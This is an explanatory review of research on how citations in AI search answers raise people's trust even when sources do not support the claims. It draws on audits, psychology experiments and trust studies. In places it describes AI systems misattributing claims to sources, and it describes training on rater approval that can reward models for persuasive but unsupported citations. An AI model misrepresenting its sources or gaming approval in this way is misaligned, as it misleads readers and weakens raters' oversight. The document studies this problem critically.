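# How Citations and Displayed Evidence Raise Approval of Unsupported AI Answers

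## What a citation promises and how it can fail

AI systems that answer questions, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, now routinely cite sources with numbered links, web page titles and sometimes quoted passages. These are all displayed evidence, meaning anything a system shows with an answer as grounds for it. A citation gives readers reason to expect that the source exists and contains the claim. Often one of those expectations is false. Researchers have also found signs that people rate cited answers higher with little regard for whether the sources support them, and AI developers train models on ratings of this kind.

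### How a system produces a cited answer

A generative search engine searches the web and writes an answer with links to its sources. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited four of them (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) but left out ChatGPT, which did not yet give in-line citations. Web search has since become standard among major providers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) divides the process into three stages: the system retrieves pages, extracts usable text from them, and has a language model write the answer.

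Much of the searching and selection behind a cited answer is hidden from the reader. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data stream behind ChatGPT's answers to see what it searched for and what it discarded. With GPT-5.5 in its quick "Instant" mode, ChatGPT turned each question into one or two search queries, never using the person's exact words. It retrieved about 23 main candidate pages and cited six or seven. GPT-5.4 in "Thinking" mode ran nearly twelve queries per question, retrieved about 74 candidates and cited fewer than eight.

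The model then writes the answer. An instruction template that researchers use to imitate such engines, reprinted in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), tells the model to follow every sentence with a citation that fully supports all the information in it. The template includes no step that compares the finished sentence with the page. The model has also learned a great deal in training that no retrieved page contains. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put commercial questions to a small ChatGPT model. Every page it cited came from its own search, but 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page, so part of the text apparently came from what it had learned in training.

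Deep research agents do the same job at greater length, so they give more links. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans sub-questions, retrieves and reads sources, updates what it has so far, and repeats these steps until it can write a report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that Google's deep research agent gave 113 links per question in tests and OpenAI's gave 41, while ordinary models with search gave 3 to 24.

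Some agents also assign research and writing to separate components. The system in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has a planner, several researchers that each write a one-page note, a registry of web addresses the researchers have verified, and a writer that composes the report. The writer may paraphrase a note that already paraphrases a page, or take a fact from only a title in the registry. A claim can therefore change between the page and the report, even though the report still links to that page.

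### How human ratings train a model

Developers shape how a model answers by training it on human judgments of its answers. The people who give these judgments are called raters. The most common judgment is a preference vote, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question.

OpenAI's WebGPT is an early and well-documented case with citations. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links and quote extracts, which then became the references for its answer. People first used the same browser to answer questions themselves, and the model learned to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Raters then compared pairs of model answers, each with its own references, about 21,500 times. On most of these votes the team trained a reward model, a second model that takes a question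 and a cited answer and returns a single number, r. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

The scores can improve answers in two ways. In the simpler method, the model writes 64 answers and the one with the highest score is kept. The other method, reinforcement learning, adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of a model that only imitated people 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement-learning answers to them 58% of the time. Both methods raise predicted approval. Approval here means any favorable human judgment, whether a vote, a trust score or a usefulness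 rating. WebGPT's raters could also annotate answers in more detail, but only their overall verdicts were used in training.

DeepMind's GopherCite showed raters more of the evidence by giving one word-for-word quotation with each answer (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Raters marked whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. The reward model was trained on both the preferences and the marks. Like the raters, it received the quotation without the rest of the document, so a quotation taken out of context could get a good rating from both.

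### Six links from existence to truth

A citation must meet six conditions to do everything a reader could want: the source exists, the link opens, the page is on the subject, the page supports the claim, the source is reliable, and the claim is true. A citation can meet any of the first five and still fail the next.

The most basic promise of a citation is that its source exists. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, describes a report that cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" as legal authority. The title sounds official, but the checking procedure could not trace it to any valid legal document. To check web addresses, Rao and colleagues looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They treated a link as stale if the archive had a copy. If it had none, the link probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete,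 so the verdict on any single link is uncertain. Across ten models and agents, 5 to 18% of links failed to open and 3 to 13% had no archived copy.

A real source can also become unavailable. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 761,495 citations from ten models, describes a GPT-5 answer that cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address taken offline in June 2025. The source was highly authoritative, but the reader could not open it.

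Most failed citations, however, point to a real source that does not support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions from 15 models. Only 1.6% pointed to a provision that does not exist, while 45.2% pointed to a real one that did not support the claim. A check for existence alone would have passed about 97% of the bad citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found the same pattern in deep research reports. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page backed the specific facts in only 39 to 77% of cases, depending on the model. They call the last measure "Fact Check" and refer to it as factual accuracy, but it compares the claim only with the cited page, so a true claim fails if the page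 does not contain it.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of support. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". Some inference is allowed. For example, a paragraph that dates George Harrison's birth to February 1943 and his first solo album to November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album was released, even though the paragraph doesn't contain the number 25. By design, the test does not cover whether P is right.

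This definition leaves some borderline cases. In one example from Seo and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 "did not die", called survival a trivially narrow standard, and linked to a page of the US Centers for Disease Control. The citation received the lowest score for fidelity, and the figure is not on the page. But the page does estimate 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, from which a reader can calculate the 99.4%. Rashkin and colleagues list such calculations among the hard cases. Under their test, a reader might well accept the number but reject the commentary, so published rates of support depend partly on how judges decide such cases.

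An answer can reproduce its source accurately even when the source is unreliable. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its source, a fitness app's marketing blog, almost word for word. Seo and colleagues gave this citation full marks for fidelity and the lowest mark for suitability. Across their collection, 22.2% of citations failed on fidelity alone and 19.8% on suitability alone, so checking only one would have missed many failures.

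Finally, a citation can support an answer that is false. When Menick and colleagues asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted an encyclopedia-style entry containing the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. On a set of questions about popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of the system's answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Part of the problem is that the system must quote a source, and few pages say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so it has little to quote for the true answer.

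### One answer with five citations

An example set in the fictional town of Easterby shows these failures side by side. Someone asks an AI system how the new bus lane on Mill Road has worked out. The system answers in five sentences and cites a source for each.

| Sentence in the answer | Source shown | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The lane opened in March 2024. | Easterby Council, "Mill Road bus lane opens" | Sound. The council's notice gives this date, and the date is right. |
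| Buses now take 14 minutes instead of 19. | Easterby Transport Institute, "Mill Road journey times" | Fabricated. There is no such institute or page. The times happen to be correct. |
| Traffic on the side streets has not increased. | Easterby Council, "Resident parking permits" | Real but irrelevant. The page covers parking only. Traffic has in fact increased. |
| Most shopkeepers support the lane. | Easterby Gazette, "Traders on the bus lane" | Misquoted. The article reports that 12 of 40 shopkeepers support it. |
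| The lane cost £2.1 million. | Easterby Gazette, "Bus lane bill revealed" | Faithful to a source that is wrong. The reporter swapped two digits; the cost was £1.2 million. |

Before opening any links, the reader sees no difference between the five claims, each a plain statement with a link to a believable local source. A program that tests links would catch only the invented institute. Checking whether each page covers the right subject would also expose the parking page, and reading the article on traders would reveal the misquotation. Comparing the answer with its sources would not reveal the wrong cost, because the answer reports the article correctly, so the reader would have to check the council's accounts.

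Liu and colleagues show a similar real answer from 2023, about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope, with three citations. Two linked to NASA's website; one fully supported its sentence, and the other did not support its sentence at all. The third linked to a CNN page that partially supported its sentence.

### Support, truth and approval

In the Easterby answer, the date is both supported and true, the cost is supported but false, and the journey times are true but unsupported. An answer is unsupported when the displayed sources do not back its claims, though it may still be right. Audits usually measure citation recall, the share of statements with full support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement. Neither measures how often answers are true.

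Seo and colleagues report a case in which ten models answered a question about vitamin A in fish oil and all reached the same conclusion. Every citation from Anthropic's two models matched its source, but for several other models, 80 to 100% of the citations misrepresented their source. In another of their cases, a model correctly described the architecture of an image-recognition system but credited the details to a tutorial that does not contain them. This is misattribution, citing a real source for something it does not support. *Citation Failure* (2025) similarly distinguishes citation failure from response failure, in which the answer itself is invalid.

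Approval is distinct from both support and truth. *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of more than 12,000 preference votes on answers from AI systems with search, treats the winning answer as the one that suited the user better, not necessarily the correct one. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues wrote that WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but that its answers also looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations, and that people might rely on them too much.

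Suppose that citations raise approval whether or not they support the answer, that many of them don't, and that raters seldom open the sources. Then a reward model trained on approval learns to give higher scores to answers with citations, and a model trained against it is rewarded even for citing sources that don't support its claims.

Each premise is an empirical claim that could be false, or true only in some settings. A GopherCite rater who sees a short quotation and is told to judge it is in a different position from a casual visitor choosing between two long answers. The premises also don't establish the conclusion on their own, because a reward that ignores support favors bad citations only where they are easier to produce or look more persuasive than good ones. Nakano and colleagues thought bad citations were likely to look more persuasive, since their procedure rewarded a model for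 picking references that raters would find convincing, even when those references did not represent the evidence fairly.

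## Why people believe evidence they have not read

If links like those in the Easterby answer make an answer more convincing even to readers who don't open them, the content of the sources cannot be the reason. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several other explanations, which lead to different predictions about when a citation will persuade.

### Three explanations and what they predict

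A citation may work as a shortcut, because noticing a link is much quicker than reading the source. Psychologists use the term heuristic processing for judging a message by an easily noticed cue and a rule of thumb, such as "claims with references are usually sound", instead of working through the content. People are expected to do this most when reading takes a lot of effort, when little is at stake, or when they know little about the subject. Eika and Sandnes (2022), in *Starstruck by journal prestige and citation counts?*, asked 148 students which features of a reference made it look trustworthy. The students gave most weight to how often other works had cited the publication and how recent it was, both of which can be checked without reading it. A high citation count can mislead, since it includes citations by critics.

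Another explanation is social proof, the tendency to take other people's behavior as a guide to one's own. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas on AI answers and applied social proof to citations, where a link suggests that some outside source endorses the answer. That inference can be wrong, because whoever wrote the cited page has usually never seen the answer, and endorses its claim only if the page contains it.

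A link may also reassure people because it gives them a way to check the answer. According to Ding and colleagues, being able to check an answer raises trust even in people who never do, much as a refund policy reassures customers who never return anything. If so, people who leave a source unopened may already trust the answer, and opening it would be a sign of doubt.

Ding and colleagues trace this idea, "trust as anti-monitoring", to the philosopher Annette Baier, but it is largely a later development. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier describes trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People who trust someone let that person look after something they care about, with some discretion in how. Baier mentions "carefully monitored trust" in passing, as a cautious form of trust, so monitoring does not rule trust out. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability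 Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), credit the anti-monitoring account to several authors and use it to connect an AI system's trustworthiness with the need to monitor it.

Baier also separates trust from reliance. Kant's neighbors used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not let down, because they depended on his habits, not his goodwill. By this distinction, a reader who sees no goodwill in software can only rely on it, and needs to know how regularly it cites sources that support its claims.

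The three explanations can all be true at once, and social proof can itself serve as a shortcut. But they differ about some changes that an experimenter can make:

| Change | Shortcut | Social proof | Ability to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sources instead of one | Little further gain once the answer looks sourced | Higher approval | Little further gain |
| The sources are named, but readers cannot open them | Little loss | Little loss | Much of the effect disappears |
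| Some readers open the sources | Their approval depends on what they find | Their approval depends on what they find | They already trusted the answer less |

The last row is hard to test. People who open a source and then report low trust may have doubted the answer all along or found that the source was bad. An experimenter has to ask about trust before they open the source to tell which.

### Empty reasons at the copying machine

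The best-known evidence that people respond to the form of a justification is much older than AI search. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, ran an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a library copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked each of them to let the experimenter go first. Some heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favor was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares who agreed:

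| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favor | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of complying when a request comes with a reason. They start to consider the reason only when the favor would inconvenience them. If citations work the same way, a link that doesn't support the answer would be as persuasive as one that does when the question is idle, but not when it is important.

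But the groups were very small. The famous result is a difference of five people, with 14 out of 15 agreeing instead of nine. The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalyzed the figures in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). For small favors, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, which puts the effect just over two standard errors from zero. The evidence that empty reasons work better for small favors than for large ones is even weaker, with a difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19. Gelman says that such noisy data give the theory little support, but not that the theory is wrong.

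A partial replication went against Langer's result. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Folkes had experimenters make requests at copying machines and give different reasons. People agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they had evidently taken in the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original pattern either. But Folkes did not repeat the original wording and conditions exactly, and Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

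People usually cite the study for a much stronger claim. Gelman quotes a marketing book in which Jonah Berger wrote that people were persuaded by the word "because" rather than by the reason itself. He also quotes an article in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people accepted almost any statement phrased as an explanation. But in the study, three quarters of the people asked for a large favor refused when given the empty reason. Human authors therefore also cite real sources for things those sources do not show, and few readers seem to have noticed in this case.

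### Irrelevant neuroscience and uninformative photographs

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an added statement about the brain that was irrelevant to the logic. Non-experts found explanations more satisfying when they included the neuroscience, especially if the explanations were bad, but neuroscience experts did not.

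The evidence that pictures of the brain persuade readers is weaker than the evidence that words about the brain do. According to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, McCabe and Castel found that brain images made the reasoning in a scientific text seem better, but a large replication found little or no such effect.

The effect of ordinary photographs has held up better. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities, many of them obscure, and gave them about three seconds to judge a claim about each one. Half the students judged "This famous person is alive" and the other half "This famous person is dead". Some names came with a photo of the person at work, which did not show whether the person was still alive. For unfamiliar names, the photo made students more likely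 to answer "true", whichever claim they were judging. The photos' value as evidence can hardly explain this, because the same photo cannot support both claims.

In another experiment, short verbal descriptions of details such as hair and occupation had about the same effect as the photos. Newman and colleagues suggest that any related detail makes it easier to imagine that a claim is true, and that people mistake this ease for evidence. In a later pilot test, one volunteer was asked whether macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. The volunteer looked at a photo of the nuts and said yes, because "they kind of look like peaches".

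A fourth explanation for the effect of citations is that a source title on the right subject may make a claim easier to imagine, even if the source doesn't support it. Small features of a source can also affect whether people believe a claim. *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims* (Newman, Sanson and colleagues, 2014) found that claims seemed truer when they came from people whose names were easy to say.

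The photo effect has limits. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), Newman, Garry and colleagues report eight experiments with trivia claims. In one, 65 students rated false claims from 1 (definitely false) to 9 (definitely true). The effect was real but small, with an average rating of 5.25 with a related photo, 5.11 with an unrelated photo and 5.06 with none. When some claims had unrelated photos and the rest had none, the photos lowered belief. Photos made no difference in two experiments, with 301 people each, in which each participant saw only one type of item and so had nothing to compare it with.

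If citations act like these photos, their effect depends heavily on whether people see both cited and uncited answers. A rater comparing a cited answer with an uncited one sees the contrast, while a person whose AI system always cites sources does not. The citation effect could then be larger in the preference votes used to train models than in everyday use, and an experiment that showed each person only cited or only uncited answers could miss it. The analogy is imperfect because people can see at once whether a photo is related to a claim, but they can't tell this from a numbered link alone.

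### Scientific references in false articles

Experiments with human-written misinformation are closer to the case of AI answers. *Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments with 382 to 605 Americans each. Participants read an article with a false claim, either that a government laboratory had created a fictional "Valza Virus" or that genetically modified food causes tumors. One version cited scientists and their studies, and the other cited activists. People who trusted science were more likely to believe and share the false claims when the article cited scientists than when it cited activists.

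This comparison is between two types of source, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having a source at all. It does suggest that a reference persuades readers who respect its apparent source, as the shortcut explanation predicts. In the fourth experiment, O'Brien and colleagues found that a reminder of the value of critical evaluation reduced belief in the false claims, while a reminder of the value of trusting science did not. Because every article was false, the result cannot show whether the first reminder made people better judges or just more doubtful of everything.

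When 85 undergraduates read pseudoscientific texts, adding academic references raised the texts' credibility ratings by about 0.8 standard deviations and made them seem more scientific, but did not change the students' belief in the pseudoscience. This matters for training AI models because a rater can give a high score to an answer that looks credible without being persuaded by it.

### When is it reasonable to trust an unread citation?

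Nobody can check everything, and a closed citation can still be good evidence. How good depends on how much more often true claims carry citations than false ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds that a cited claim is true = odds before seeing the citation × (share of true claims with citations / share of false claims with citations)

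Suppose, using invented numbers, that human authors give citations for 80% of their true claims and 20% of their false ones. A citation then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 80/20 = 4, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Out of 100 true and 100 false claims, 80 true ones and 20 false ones have citations. A reader who sees a citation can therefore be 80% confident that the claim is true, instead of 50%, without opening the source.

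Now suppose that an AI system attaches citations to 80% of its claims, whether they are true or false. Of the same 200 claims, 80 true ones and 80 false ones have citations. The ratio is 1, so a citation doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. A reader who still multiplies the odds by four will be 80% confident in the cited claims, only half of which are true.

The human ratio can be high because an author who cites falsely has to find or invent a source, and anyone who looks it up may expose the author. Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. Shoppers who no longer trust a shopkeeper can still rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and readers can likewise rely on an author's fear of exposure. Han, Manoharan and colleagues write in *When Citations Lead Nowhere* that for many years most incorrect references were ordinary mistakes, such as a misspelled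 name or a wrong year. A language model can produce a plausible reference for a false claim as easily as for a true one. So the habit of believing citations without reading them, which served readers well with human authors, can mislead them with AI even though they are no more careless than before.

Citations from AI systems can carry some information. Ding and colleagues note that retrieving outside sources tends to make answers more accurate, and if a system cites only when it has searched, a citation is a sign that it searched. Suppose it searches for half of all questions and gets 75% of those right, and gets 60% of the others right. A cited answer is then right 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for all answers. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which makes the citation real evidence that the answer is right, but much weaker evidence than a ratio of 4 would be.

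Even this signal depends on when the system searches and cites. If it also adds links to answers it wrote without searching, the ratio falls back toward 1. If it searches mainly when questions are hard, the ratio can fall below 1. For example, cited answers to hard questions might be right 55% of the time and uncited answers to easy ones 85%, even though searching helped with every hard question.

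Extra citations can add less evidence than social proof suggests when one system picks all the pages from the same search, because a single mistake can affect them all. Five independent citations with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024, but five from the same search may multiply them by barely more than 4.

These calculations concern truth, not support. A reader may be right to believe an answer and wrong to repeat its citation.

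Readers can estimate how often a system's sources support its claims by opening a few links at random. If only half of a system's citations supported their claims, five randomly chosen links would all pass a check about 3% of the time. *Baier's Hume*, a chapter on Baier's work, lists two ways trust can go wrong: people can trust so little that they constantly check and test, or so much that any check seems like an insult. Readers can avoid both by checking a few links occasionally.

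## Experiments that change the citations and keep the answer

The citation effect is the change in approval when citations appear and the answer stays the same. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to see answers with or without citations and comparing the ratings. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments from spring 2024. Citations raised trust slightly in both. Both teams also concluded that bad citations raise trust, but each tested only certain kinds of bad citation.

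### Answers to people's own questions

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the experimenters' website cut them to three sentences. The experimenters randomly chose whether each participant saw zero, one or five citations with every answer, and whether the citations were relevant or random.

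For relevant citations, the website searched Google for pages related to the finished answer and cited the top results. For random citations, it used links it had found for other people's questions. Both kinds appeared as a number in square brackets that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it.

A "relevant" page may not support the answer. The search ran after the answer was written, and the experiment included no check that the pages contained the answer's claims. People also asked different questions, so the answers varied. Random assignment makes the groups' answers similar on average, but not identical.

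Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both cited groups scored significantly higher than the uncited group, but the difference between one citation and five could easily be chance. This counts against the simplest version of social proof, in which five endorsements should persuade more than one. But participants who never hovered over a citation number could not tell who was supposedly endorsing the answer.

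The evidence is weaker than the total of 3,040 ratings suggests. Each person gave about ten of them, and someone who trusts one answer will probably trust the next. The published analysis code treats every rating as independent. The usual correction multiplies the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, by

√(1 + 9ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If ρ is one third, an assumed but plausible value, the standard error doubles. After adjustment for age, education and other traits, citations raised trust by 0.39 points. That is more than four standard errors from zero before the correction and about two after it.

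### Did random citations raise trust?

In the abstract of the published version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), the team writes that the increase in trust held even when the citations were random. The supplement gives two figures that bear on this. Having citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and having random ones instead of relevant ones lowered it by 0.268. The net effect of random citations compared with none is therefore

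0.394 − 0.268 = +0.126 points

on a scale from 1 to 10. Ding and colleagues did not test whether this sum differs from zero. The group sizes imply a standard error of about 0.11 even without the correction, so the true effect could well be nothing.

The average ratings suggest a somewhat larger effect. Cited answers averaged 8.14 overall. If random citations scored 0.268 below relevant ones, answers with random citations averaged about 7.99, or 0.26 above uncited answers. This difference would not be reliably different from zero either if the standard error were doubled.

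The design provides a better argument for the claim. Participants could tell a random citation from a relevant one only by moving the pointer over it, which they did in just 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). In the rest, both kinds should have had the same effect, so if unopened citations raise trust at all, random ones do too.

The same reasoning makes the 0.268-point gap between random and relevant citations hard to explain. If the gap came only from the one in ten answers where people saw an address, random citations would need to have lowered trust in those answers by nearly three points. But when people checked random citations, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Ding and colleagues also looked for a drop in trust in later answers after someone noticed an odd address, and found none. Much of the gap may therefore be a chance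 difference between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw relevant ones.

### Does checking lower trust?

Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one during the experiment. These were 59 of the 101 people shown five citations per answer and 24 of the 96 shown one. People may be more curious when there are five citations, but their pointer is also more likely to cross one by accident. Checking a citation meant only seeing its web address, which can reveal that a site is irrelevant but not whether a relevant page supports the answer.

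Participants gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. This doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because they chose which answers to check, and by the anti-monitoring theory they would have chosen the ones they already doubted. The abstract describes the result as a decrease in trust when participants checked the citations, which could suggest that checking was the cause.

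This also makes it hard to interpret their comparison between checked random citations and no citations. Answers with checked random citations averaged 7.55 and answers without citations averaged 7.73, a difference that chance can easily explain (p = 0.38). Seeing an irrelevant address might cancel the benefit of having a citation. But if people checked mainly doubtful answers, those answers might have scored below 7.73 even without citations. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to choose at random which answers people check.

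### The same Google answers with and without references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the wording of the answers fixed. They collected Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions, most of them about public policy, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how governments fight inflation. They showed all nine answers to each of 4,927 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The 785 people in the reference group saw the answers with clickable sources, and the 814 in the control group saw them without sources.

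Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, on scales from 1 to 7. After reversing the scale for bias, Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend who was interested in the topic. Other groups saw different changes, which help to show how large the effect of references was:

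| Compared with the plain AI answer | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References added | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Uncertainty highlighted in color | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.043 | +0.141 |

An average gain of 0.091 is equivalent to one person in eleven raising their trust score by one point and nobody else changing theirs. It is roughly 0.08 standard deviations, about half the size of Ding and colleagues' effect on the same measure.

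In the main analysis, chance alone would produce effects as large as those of references less than 0.1% of the time. But this analysis, too, treats ratings by the same person as independent. Li and Aral also ran a stricter test, in which they shuffled the group assignments 500 times. An effect as large appeared in 3.0% of the shuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing. The effect of references is therefore probably real, but the evidence is moderate.

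References had significantly larger effects on people without a college degree, people outside the technology industry, and Democrats. Li and Aral's conclusion also lists people with little experience of generative AI, but their results show no significant difference by how often people used it. References significantly raised trust for only three of the nine questions, those about jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. The average effect was so small that the results for the other six questions don't rule out an effect.

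The study does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) still cite it as a preprint in *The Rise of AI Search*. They also report that in 2025 Google showed references with 92% of its AI answers to questions unrelated to Covid. Answers without citations, like those in the control group, are therefore now unusual on Google.

In both experiments, each participant saw either only cited answers or only uncited ones. Citations therefore raised trust even when participants had no uncited answers for comparison, whereas Newman's photographs seemed to have an effect only when participants also saw claims without photographs.

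### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral also tested whether it matters if the references are valid. For each person in the reference group, they picked three of the seven answers at random and replaced one link in each with a bad one. The bad link was broken for five of the questions and opened an irrelevant page for the other two.

The bad link changed trust by −0.021 points (with uncertainty from roughly −0.05 to +0.01) and willingness to share by −0.008. Neither change was significant. One bad link therefore probably removed no more than about half of the trust that references had added.

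This supports a narrower claim than the abstract's claim that references raise trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated". The other links in the altered answers still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when every source is bad. The estimate for irrelevant pages is also much less precise than the one for broken links. It was −0.009, with a range from roughly −0.14 to +0.12, so an irrelevant page could have canceled the whole benefit of references without the experiment detecting it.

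People with references spent about six seconds longer on each page and made 0.33 more clicks. The clicks include those on the rating questions, so they don't show how often people opened a source. Bad links had no significant effect on either measure. Participants spent the most time on their first answer, but a bad link there did not significantly lower their trust in that answer or later ones. The most likely explanation is that few people noticed the bad links.

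### Later and smaller experiments

*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots*, a 2025 paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, found no significant effect of citations. Its 66 participants, all liberal or conservative Americans, each saw screenshots of six chatbot answers to divisive political questions. The answers took a liberal, moderate or conservative position, and half came with three citations each. On a seven-point scale, participants rated chatbots that agreed with their views about 0.55 points higher for competence and 0.97 points higher for morality than chatbots that challenged them.

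Citations may matter less when people have already made up their minds. Ding and colleagues' participants could phrase political questions to suit their own views, and their trust in the answers to those questions was about 0.3 points higher than in other answers. But the study's 66 participants were too few to detect an effect as small as Li and Aral's. The researchers also generated the cited and uncited answers separately, telling the chatbots to include either three citations or none, so the answers may have differed in other ways.

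How an interface displays sources seems to matter little to how people perceive the answers. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) compared four formats, including a sidebar and lists that people had to expand, with 394 participants. People hovered over sources much more often when the sources were more visible, but they rarely clicked, and their perceptions differed little. The sidebar did change how much participants came to agree with what they read. Because every format included sources, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of having them.

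Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot study in which six people saw quiz questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Each answer had a source that either supported it or was clearly unrelated. When the AI expressed no uncertainty, people accepted 63% of answers with matching sources and 60% of answers with unrelated ones. But among answers whose source they had opened, whether or not the AI had expressed uncertainty, they accepted 58% of those with matching sources and 16% of those with unrelated ones.

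This is the pattern to expect if people notice bad sources only when they open them. However, the published figures also imply that when participants left the source closed, they accepted nearly all of the 56 answers with an unrelated source but only about 40 of the 64 with a matching one. They had no obvious way to tell these sources apart without opening them, so the pilot's numbers deserve little weight.

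Rejecting an answer because its source is unrelated can also be a mistake. Sohn and colleagues made half of the answers correct in every condition, so participants could not tell from an unrelated source whether an answer was true. Those who rejected most answers with unrelated sources were right to reject the citations, but they probably also rejected many correct answers.

### Varying the truth of the answer

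Neither of the two main experiments varied whether the answers were true. They therefore measure how much citations raise trust on average, but not whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. That depends on two separate effects:

- *a* = the change in trust when citations are added to true answers
- *b* = the change in trust when citations are added to false answers

An average rise in trust doesn't show whether citations help people tell true answers from false ones. If citations raise trust in true answers more than in false ones, the gap in trust between them widens. If they raise trust in false answers more, the gap narrows. If they raise both equally, people trust all the answers more but judge them no better.

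Two of the Google answers that Li and Aral collected contained errors. The answer about inflation recommended tax cuts and higher government spending, and cited an article on how governments fight *deflation*. The answer about vaccines gave a much narrower age range for a booster than its source did. References significantly raised trust in the inflation answer but not in the vaccine answer. So citations can make people trust a wrong answer more, even when the source's title hints at the mistake. But two accidental errors on different subjects can't show whether *a* or *b* is larger.

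In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) varied both the display and whether the answer was correct. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot conversation about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong answers contained serious errors, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Each screenshot showed source icons below the answer, a statement of the AI's confidence, both, or neither.

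Participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and that of incorrect answers 3.63. Source icons alone made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy compared with a plain answer. After participants learned whether the answer was correct, their trust depended mostly on that, and the display no longer had any effect.

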